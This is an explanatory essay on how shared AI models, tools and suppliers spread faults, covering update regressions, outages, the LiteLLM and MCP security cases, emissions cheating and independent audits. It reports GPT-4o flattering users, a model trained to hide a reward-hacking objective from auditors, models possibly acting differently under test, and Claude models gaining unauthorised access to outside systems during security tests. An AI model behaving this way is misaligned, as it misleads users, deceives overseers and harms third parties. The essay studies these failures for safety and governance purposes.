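On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first post about the update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how it happened.

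OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making the kinds that score well more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

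The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

Trying an update on a few users first, as CrowdStrike now does, works well for catching crashes because they are obvious. Flattering answers are harder to catch this way because they can look like successes. OpenAI also judged its trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the flattery.

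By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

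### Which products an update reaches

Willison (*2nd May 2025*, 2025) notes that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated five times. Other companies' products didn't necessarily use that version. An adopter using an API can often choose between a dated version, which the supplier promises not to retrain, and a general name that points to the newest version. A product on a dated version of GPT-4o would have behaved that weekend as it had the week before. OpenAI also offered developers a name that followed the ChatGPT version, and products using it may well have become more agreeable too.

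A supplier can also change its own products without touching the model. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long the assistant reasoned by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April a bug made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. Users found it forgetful and repetitive.
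- On 16 April Anthropic told the assistant to keep its answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary grumbling at first. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. A firm whose product was built with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making AI agents, could have had trouble. The API was unaffected, so a clinic that sent its questions directly to the same models would have noticed nothing.

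### The price of staying on an old version

Suppose the clinic stays on one version of the model and the carmaker always uses the newest. When the supplier fixes a fault that makes the model misread dates, the carmaker's assistant improves that day. The clinic's assistant keeps booking wrong appointments until staff test the new version and switch to it. If the next update makes the model too willing to agree with patients about their symptoms, the clinic avoids that fault as long as it stays on the older version.

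In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing it, so an adopter that always waited two weeks would have avoided it. That adopter would also get every improvement two weeks late. But OpenAI found the problem partly through user feedback, so if all adopters waited two weeks, they might just discover the same faults two weeks later.

An adopter also cannot stay on an old hosted version forever, because the supplier needs the computers for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and removed it from the API that July, after three months' notice. Three months is probably plenty for the carmaker but could be tight for the bank, which must repeat its fine-tuning.

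One benefit of fixing a model version is that adopters can choose when to switch, so a bad new version reaches them gradually and the first to switch can warn the rest. Retiring the old version can undo this benefit, because the common deadline pushes everyone who hasn't switched onto the new version at about the same time.

### When the model hasn't changed but its answers have

A product that stays on one version of a model can still be affected by faults in the systems that run it. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and the effect grew in the last week. A separate bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The incident affected the API as well as Anthropic's own products,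 so other companies' customers could have received the bad answers.

Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. A single adopter would have struggled to find them. If 1% of answers were bad, a clinic that sent the model 100 test questions a day would usually get no more than two bad answers, and those would be hard to distinguish from the model's normal mistakes. The supplier handles far more requests and can compare complaints from many customers, but it may not know what a good answer to the clinic's questions looks like.

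Outages are easier to notice. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic's website, API and programming tools began returning errors at 14:00 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) records that a second fault then stopped many people from signing in or starting new chats. Most services were back by 14:59, but some messages sent in that hour may have been lost.

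Another fault on 23 November caused errors across all of Anthropic's current models, so switching to a different Claude model might not have avoided them. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists its duration as 1 hour 18 minutes. Two days later ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The tracker rated both incidents as affecting only some users, so duration alone is a poor measure of the damage. A product that fails completely for ten minutes may annoy its customers more than one that fails one request in 100 all afternoon.

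### Did a second supplier help?

GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, sells a programming assistant called Copilot that offers models from several suppliers. In each of these incidents in 2026, the fault lay with a supplier:

| Date | What failed in Copilot | Requests to those models that failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Up to 14.17% | About 1 hour 26 minutes |
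| 23 February | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% on average | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 16 July | Claude Fable 5 | 1.4% on average, 30.85% at worst | 4 hours 31 minutes |
| 29 July | Claude Fable 5 | 21% at worst | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 31 August | Many OpenAI models | No published figure | At least 43 minutes |

Having other models available helped. In the first of these incidents, GitHub (2026) reported no trouble with any other model. On 29 July, more than a fifth of requests to Fable 5 were failing at the peak, but on average only 0.006% of all Copilot requests failed, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026).

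A backup model sometimes has to come from another company. GitHub's *Elevated rate of errors for OpenAI models provided by Copilot* (2026) lists several generations of OpenAI models that were unavailable together on 31 August. An adopter whose backup was an older OpenAI model could have lost both. GitHub's updates during the incident, copied in Pingoru's *GitHub incident* (2026), described the other models in Copilot as unaffected.

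Users also had to know that they should switch. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) describes automatic messages in February that pointed users to other models. But in July, GitHub posted its first public notice about Fable 5 at 21:05, three and a half hours after the errors began, according to the times in its *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). Automatic switching is better because users don't have to act. In November 2025, for example, Copilot automatically moved code-completion requests to working hosts, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025).

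GitHub partly caused Copilot's worst failure of that winter. On 13 January, a mistake in its settings during a model update caused an average of 18% of requests to fail, and all of them at the peak. GitHub reversed the change within 46 minutes, but trouble at OpenAI then delayed full recovery (GitHub, 2026). Using more suppliers doesn't protect an adopter from a fault in the part of its product that connects to all of them.

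If two suppliers each failed for 20 hours a year, and their failures were independent, both would be down together for less than three minutes a year on average. But their failures may not be independent. Chowdhury (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* that Claude, Gemini and Grok all had disruptions during a large ChatGPT outage on 3 September 2026. This does not prove a common cause, but an adopter who switched from ChatGPT to one of the others that day might still have had trouble.

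A programmer who switches models in Copilot can review the new model's code and reject it, but a clinic can't safely send patients' questions to a model it has never tested. To have a backup model ready, the clinic would have to keep a second set of instructions and tests up to date. The bank would have to pay for fine-tuning twice. During a short outage, both might do better to pass urgent questions to their staff.

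### A poisoned package between adopters and their suppliers

Using several suppliers can introduce another shared component. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers in the same way. It had 95 million downloads in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package, to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. NHS Digital warned in an alert that they could steal passwords and other secrets, and could survive a restart. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The times in the NHS alert imply about three hours. Either period is short, but a program that automatically installs new versions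 needs only a few seconds to install a malicious one.

LiteLLM believed that the attack had come through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. In a notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, it also said that customers running its official Docker image, a ready-made package, were safe. The image specified exact versions of the software it needed and didn't take the new ones from PyPI. Using exact versions had the same advantage here as it does with models, but it would have been a disadvantage if the new versions had contained an urgent repair.

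### Who is responsible for safe use of MCP?

MCP is a protocol that connects AI applications to tools such as calendars and databases. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard and warns that its use has spread faster than its security has developed. For instance, proof of identity is optional, and many adopters leave it out. A tool that a user has approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

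The biggest dispute is about MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. An AI application often starts one of these programs on the same computer, and the official MCP software runs whatever command the application gives it. This is safe if the command comes from a trusted developer. The firm OX Security found products in which outsiders could influence the command and thereby take control of the machine.

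OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a flaw in Anthropic's design. The firm ran commands on six live services run by companies with paying customers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, and its work led to ten officially recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports OX's estimates of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations.

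The six services are stronger evidence than the 150 million downloads, because one company can download the same software thousands of times and many products give outsiders no access to the command. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, the practitioner Smimite thinks the finding is well reported but narrower than OX's headline suggests.

Anthropic declined to change the design, telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, also considered the behaviour normal and defended it as part of MCP's flexibility. Anthropic's defence depends on each adopter building an approval step, but TechTalks describes a case in Windsurf, a program for writing code, in which a harmful change took effect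 without the developer's approval.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires applications that offer one-click installation of a tool to show the user the exact command and ask for permission. It also recommends limiting what the tool can access on the computer. The project's security policy states that its software for local connections "is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't confine the programs it starts, and that adopters who need confinement must provide it.

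This resembles the brake processor described earlier, whose maker writes down what the rest of the car must do. Anthropic has a point, since software meant to start programs must be able to do so. But a carmaker employs safety engineers to read such documents, and many MCP users have no such staff. OX argues that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same danger. A stricter default that experts could turn off would have helped users without that expertise. Every adopter would still have had to install the new version, so the change wouldn't have protected them "instantly", as OX claimed.

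Responsibility is easier to assign for faults in the project's own code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes flaws in an official example that connects AI models to Git, a system that tracks changes to code. Researchers reported the flaws in June 2025 and Anthropic fixed them in December, according to the security company Aviatrix. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* says nobody had reported an attack using them. Another flaw in the same example needed a further fix, in version 2026.1.14, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail*.

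Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes these examples as teaching material, not finished products. That makes careful code more important, because people learn from examples by copying them. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic’s Git MCP server* warned that programs closely modeled on the original were vulnerable too. Updating the original does not fix those programs, and their users may not know where the code came from.

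The project takes more care with its official toolkits, which exist for several programming languages. When someone reports a flaw in one, the maintainers check whether the others have it and try to publish all the repairs together. This should avoid gaps like those between Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and Thunderbird.

### Repairing hosted and downloaded models

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after it first announced errors, and adopters didn't have to install anything. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update took about a day. LiteLLM's users had more to do, because deleting the malicious versions from PyPI stopped new downloads but left the copies already on people's computers, and any stolen passwords still worked until their owners changed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release on 30 March, six days after the attack.

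Model weights are just as hard to recall once adopters have downloaded them. The supplier can publish a corrected model, warn people and ask websites to take down the old one, but some copies will have been fine-tuned and renamed, so these steps may miss them. However, downloaded copies keep working when the supplier has an outage.

| What happens | Adopter using the newest hosted version | Adopter using a fixed hosted version | Adopter running downloaded weights |
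|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a worse model | Gets it at once | Avoids it until it changes version | Avoids it unless it installs it |
| The supplier trains a fault out of the model | Gets the repair at once | Gets it after changing version | Has to install the new model and repeat any fine-tuning |
| The supplier improves a filter on its servers | Benefits at once | Usually benefits at once | Gets nothing |
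| The supplier's servers fail | Loses service | Loses service | Keeps working on its own computers |
| The supplier retires the version | Moves automatically | Has to move by the deadline | Can keep it indefinitely |

A filter on the supplier's servers is useful when a fault is too dangerous to leave until adopters change version. Suppose a clinic stays on one version of a model so that its behavior won't change unexpectedly, and that version recommends a lethal dose of a common medicine. The supplier could retrain the model, but that would break its promise to keep the version unchanged. It could instead leave the model alone and block the dangerous answer that afternoon. A hospital running a downloaded copy would be protected only after it learned of the danger and acted on it.

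## Who can inspect a shared component

A shared component should make faults easier to find, because one examination can serve every product that contains it. Hedden and Raghavan rely on this when they argue that a single hiring algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. But the supplier controls access to the component, and adopters may be unable to inspect it or unwilling to pay someone who can.

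Suppose a thorough examination of a shared program costs 200,000 euros and would save each of 20 adopters 30,000 euros. Together they would save 600,000 euros, three times the cost. But an adopter that paid for it alone would lose 170,000 euros, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts connections to many of the world's websites. But a flaw later known as Heartbleed was in the released version from March 2012, and nobody reported it until April 2014. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it. Within weeks of the discovery, a group of them pledged more than $3 million to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

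### Emissions cheating in Bosch's engine software

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than American limits allowed, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. The measurements couldn't show why, but in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li et al., 2017) explains how the software worked.

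The Volkswagens used the EDC17, an engine computer that Bosch sold to several carmakers. In a laboratory test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The Volkswagen software normally started in a low-emission mode and compared the distance and time driven with the schedules of known tests. Once the drive no longer matched any of them, the software switched to other settings, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. From 2009, newer versions also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, a turn drivers have no reason to make on rollers.

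Bosch had supplied much the same code for many models, so the researchers could write a program to search for it. They ran the program on 926 versions of the software and found a potential cheating device in 406 of them, spanning eight years. Testing all those cars on rollers would have cost far more and probably wouldn't have revealed any cheating.

The program could find only the kind of cheating that Volkswagen used. The researchers also examined the Fiat 500X, which has the same Bosch computer, and found none of the Volkswagen code. They discovered a different device by reading the software and Bosch's documentation by hand. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car cleaned one of its catalysts less often, which saved fuel but increased pollution. The European laboratory test took about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no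 mechanism to detect a laboratory test, but a timer can have much the same effect without detecting one.

Bosch built the computer and wrote its software, which carmakers adapted to each model by setting values Bosch had left open. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers had written any of the code. They found strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had switched them on. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch 90 million euros for failing to supervise its staff properly, but they thought the initiative had come from the carmakers' employees.

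The researchers did all this without Bosch's help. They downloaded official software from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and got Bosch's documentation from sites where car enthusiasts trade such files. They couldn't be certain the documents were genuine, although the important parts matched the code. This kind of research can cover only components whose files happen to be public.

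### Secret ciphers in car keys and police radios

Megamos Crypto is a secret cipher, or method of scrambling information, that 26 car manufacturers used in their immobilisers. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless the right key is present. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found serious weaknesses in the cipher. They told the maker of the chip that used the cipher in November 2012 and planned to present their paper at a conference in August 2013.

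Volkswagen went to court, and in June 2013 the High Court in London temporarily barred the researchers from publishing the cipher. The judge accepted that academic free speech was valuable but thought publication would make it easier for criminals to steal millions of cars. The researchers had extracted the cipher from a commercial program for working with car keys. The judge thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly and that the researchers should have realised this, which also counted against them.

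The researchers replied that the program had been on sale since 2009, so criminals could already get the cipher the same way. They also said that a thief would need further information that wasn't in their paper, and that the public had a right to know about weaknesses in security it relied on. After long negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

The court's decision was difficult because carmakers couldn't fix an immobiliser with a download. Publishing the paper might have exposed owners to theft for as long as they kept their cars. But the ban didn't stop anyone who already had the program, and it prevented someone choosing a new car in 2014 from learning from the paper how weak the car's immobiliser was.

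The ciphers in TETRA, a radio system that police and emergency services use in many countries, stayed secret for much longer. TETRA is a formal standard rather than a de facto one. The European standards body ETSI published most of it in the 1990s but gave the ciphers only to firms that signed a confidentiality agreement. A standards committee can therefore be open to its members and still prevent outsiders from checking an essential part of its work.

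Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue recovered the ciphers and published their findings in July 2023. One cipher, which ETSI intended for commercial users, had 80-bit keys but gave only about as much protection as 32-bit keys, leaving an attacker about 280 trillion times fewer possibilities to try. Midnight Blue called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the term and said that export rules had limited the cipher's strength when it was designed. A power company buying the radios could read the key length in the specification but had no way to discover that most of the key added no protection.

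Midnight Blue had told the Dutch authorities more than 18 months earlier, so that manufacturers and users could prepare. The delay was nearly as long as the one the Megamos researchers faced, but Midnight Blue had agreed to it, and the time was used for warnings and repairs. ETSI later decided to publish the ciphers.

### Three kinds of access to an AI model

Inspectors can observe how an AI model behaves, examine the model itself, or read what its makers wrote about it. The people who investigated Volkswagen had a similar choice of evidence.

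| Access | Equivalent in the emissions case | What outsiders can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Measuring the car's exhaust | How often the model gives wrong or dangerous answers to their questions | The cause, and often whether the supplier has changed something since the last test |
| Weights | Reading the engine software | What happens inside the model, and how it behaves after further training | The training data, and any filters on the supplier's servers |
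| Internal records | Reading Bosch's documentation | What the supplier trained the model on, which tests it ran and what it knew | Whatever the supplier didn't record or didn't hand over |

Adopters can measure many things they care about through an API, such as how often the model misreads dates. An API can sometimes reveal more than the supplier intended. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the internal dimensions of two older OpenAI models from the API's answers for less than $20. They told the suppliers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder. A supplier can restrict what outsiders see through its API at any time, but it can't do this with weights that people have already downloaded.

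A 2025 experiment at Anthropic compared the kinds of access more directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting supposed flaws in how AI models are scored during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring favoured this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which had only an API, did not.

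One team's failure is weak evidence about what an API can reveal, especially since other people might have asked better questions. The successful teams also benefited from searching the training data, where they found documents describing the supposed flaws. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't get that data. So the experiment supports giving auditors the training data as well as the weights.

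Tests through an API can also mislead because a system may behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to do this, and an AI model may do it when it can tell that it is being tested, even if nobody intended it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought such awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

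### What METR learned from withheld material

For the March review, METR received a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic withheld from the public. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore rested partly on public evidence that isn't available before a release.

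In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined a later Anthropic report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

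Access to withheld material particularly changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring. Examples left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk while trusting the monitoring too much. That misplaced trust matters for the next model, because limited capabilities won't offer the same protection once models improve.

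The review had limits as an inspection. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so Anthropic chose what they saw. Anthropic could also have blocked publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions, but a supplier with more to hide might have used those powers.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun to treat a METR team much like employees for this purpose. It said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also said that it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

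The first results came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its public August report but said it was still less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

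The public statement was true on those figures, but readers would have learned more from "about two". The difference also affected a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

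METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are useful, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said was open to several plausible readings.

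This kind of trust is easier to justify in a field with agreed methods. An engineer certifying an airbag inflator can follow a standard test that another engineer can repeat. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore read the same records and disagree. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

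Preparing records for an inspector can reveal problems before the inspector reads them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The following month, while collecting records for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

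All four incidents happened in tests that one outside company had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. So tools for inspecting models can be shared components too, and one mistake can affect several inspections.

These reviews would be of limited use to a clinic that wanted to know whether its assistant gives safe medical advice, because one inspection serves many adopters only if it covers something they have in common. METR was looking for catastrophic risks, and it could have assessed all of them correctly without testing the model's medical advice.

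### What suppliers publish about their models

Most adopters have to rely on what suppliers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing specific information about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), down from 58 in 2024.

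Part of that fall reflects changes in the Index. The researchers revised many of their questions and added companies they hadn't assessed before, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 all the companies submitted reports on their own models. In 2025 only seven of 13 did, and the researchers compiled the rest from public information, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. A company may have become less willing to disclose information, or it may just have stopped submitting reports.

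The differences between companies are harder to explain away because they are so large. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about the data they used, the risks of their models or the steps they took to reduce those risks. All three companies faced much the same competition, so a company doesn't need to be that secretive to stay in the business.

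Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also shows that customers can affect how much companies disclose. On questions about how companies build their models, the four that sell only to other businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the others. A bank's lawyers will ask where the training data came from, but someone using a free chatbot almost certainly won't. The four companies may also have disclosed more because they were smaller and needed to stand out.

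A high score means a company has answered the questions, but the answers could still be alarming. The Index also covers one main model from each company at a particular time. The 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. A hospital choosing a model in December 2026 can learn something about the supplier's habits from these scores, but very little about the model it will use.

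### Testing without the supplier's permission

Outsiders who test a hosted model usually have to accept the supplier's terms of use, which commonly prohibit bypassing the model's safeguards or working out how it operates. The terms make sense as protection against misuse, but a researcher has to try to bypass the safeguards to find out whether they work.

Suppliers can enforce such terms by closing an account, without going to court. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator could produce pictures very close to scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account, and then others that Southen opened to continue investigating. A researcher who depends on one account for a year's work might reasonably avoid a question that could annoy the supplier.

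In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that suppliers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Suppliers would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

The promise about accounts is harder to keep because, in a supplier's records, a researcher trying hundreds of ways to get instructions for a poison looks just like someone who wants to make one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that suppliers could let independent organisations, such as universities, decide who should have research access. This would help established academics most. The Megamos and TETRA researchers would probably have qualified, but a curious user who found a serious fault by chance might not.

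Changing the law would solve only part of the problem. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it is unclear how far it covers research on problems other than security flaws, such as bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI safety research. It thought most of the obstacles came from suppliers' control over their own services, which an exemption wouldn't change.

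Researchers also need to know whom to tell about a flaw. A prompt that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others, so reporting it to one supplier can leave the rest exposed. In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a centre that would pass each report to all the suppliers it might concern. Software has a similar system, in which vulnerabilities are given public ID numbers, and the faults in products using MCP were recorded this way. But AI flaws can be harder to confirm than software vulnerabilities, which a company can usually reproduce by repeating a few steps, because a model may give a dangerous answer on only one attempt in 50.

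Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can test it without an account, and the supplier doesn't see the questions. This probably explains why so much of the research on fine-tuning used Llama and Qwen models. The public may therefore know more about the faults of open models than about those of closed models, even where the closed ones have more users.

### Which products contain which model?

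A researcher who proves that a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine would want to warn the clinics that use it, but no public register lists them. The supplier knows who pays for its API but often not what they have built, and some of its customers resell access to other firms. If the supplier released the weights, it may not know any of the adopters.

Carmakers had a much easier job with Takata's airbag inflators. Each car has an identification number, and the manufacturer's records show which inflators went into which cars. Carmakers therefore knew which cars to look for, though they struggled to find the owners.

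An assistant's answer about what model it runs on is not reliable. Its adopter may have instructed it to give a brand name instead. Models can also pick up a wrong answer from their training data. In December 2024, for example, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

Comparing answers works better. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin examined 31 commercial API services that offered Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each service and to their own copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. In 11 cases the answers differed by more than chance could explain. A company might, for instance, have compressed the model to save money, in which case its customers were not using the model whose published test results they had read.

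The method needs a reference copy, so it suits open models. It works less well on a finished product, because the adopter's instructions and fine-tuning also change the answers. Kim and colleagues found 99.9% agreement between the wrong answers of a Google model and a model from Writer, which strongly suggested a connection but couldn't establish what it was. Some products also send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest or least busy, so the model behind the product may be different an hour later.

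### Incident databases and component lists

If outsiders can't find out which products use a model, they might be able to trace the products' failures back to it. The AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm involving AI since 2020 and now has well over 1,000 incidents. Its sources are mostly news stories, so it is much more likely to include a fatal crash than a clinic's wrongly booked appointments. Journalists also seldom know which model a product uses, so the reports tend to name only the product.

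Suppose 12 companies report that their assistants misread dates. Without further details, these look like 12 small, unrelated bugs. Now suppose the reports also name the model each assistant uses, and seven of the 12 use a model that is in only 10% of all such products. If the model had nothing to do with the problem, the chance of seven or more of the 12 using it would be about 1 in 20,000. The model's supplier would have good reason to investigate, even though no single company had enough evidence to blame the model.

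This calculation needs three pieces of information that incident databases usually lack: the model and version in each product, the date of the failure, and how widely the model is used. Without usage figures, a model that appears in many reports because it is popular could be mistaken for one that fails often. Companies would also have to report small failures, which they have little reason to do if the database publishes their names. The database would probably collect more reports if companies could submit them confidentially and only the patterns were published.

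A *software bill of materials* is a list of the programs inside a product. Its value became clear in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Log4j was inside thousands of products, and many organisations did not know which of theirs contained it. A US government review board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw. An organisation with complete and current lists could have found the affected products with a search.

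The common formats for these lists can now include AI models and their training data. For a downloaded model, this works much as it does for ordinary software. The list for a Polish health assistant might include the original model, its version and the medical data used for fine-tuning. If someone found a fault in the original model, the company behind the assistant would know within minutes that it had to test its own version, though the list wouldn't show whether fine-tuning had removed the fault.

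Hosted models are harder to track in an inventory. An entry that gives only a model's general name stays the same when the supplier replaces the version behind it. Giving a dated version is better, but it wouldn't have revealed the faults in Anthropic's servers in August 2025, because the models hadn't changed. Similarly, an accurate list of the programs in O2's network might not have shown that a certificate hidden in Ericsson's software was about to expire.

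Lists also stop at the first company that refuses to provide one. If a clinic buys its assistant from a firm that rents a model from a reseller, the clinic needs every company in that chain to cooperate, and a firm whose main selling point is its "own" AI may not want to admit whose model it uses. Publishing the lists would also show attackers every product that contains a component they know how to break. Adopters could instead share them in confidence with their customers and a regulator, who could search them when somebody reports a fault. Some laws already require companies to disclose part of this information, but a regulator looking for every product built on a particular model would still have to ask the companies one by one.

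## Contracts and laws that govern shared suppliers

Once someone has traced a fault to a supplier, contracts and laws determine who must repair it, who else must be told and who pays for the damage. The main arrangements solve different problems, and most are too new to have much of a track record.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Who pays | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Who bears a loss, and what the supplier has to tell the adopter | Mostly the adopter, because suppliers cap their liability | Published terms and a few lawsuits |
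| Legal duties along the supply chain | Adopters know too little about the component | The supplier, and adopters with risky uses | Little; many duties haven't started |
| Direct supervision | Many firms depend on one supplier | The supplier, through fees and compliance costs | Lists of suppliers, but no major test |
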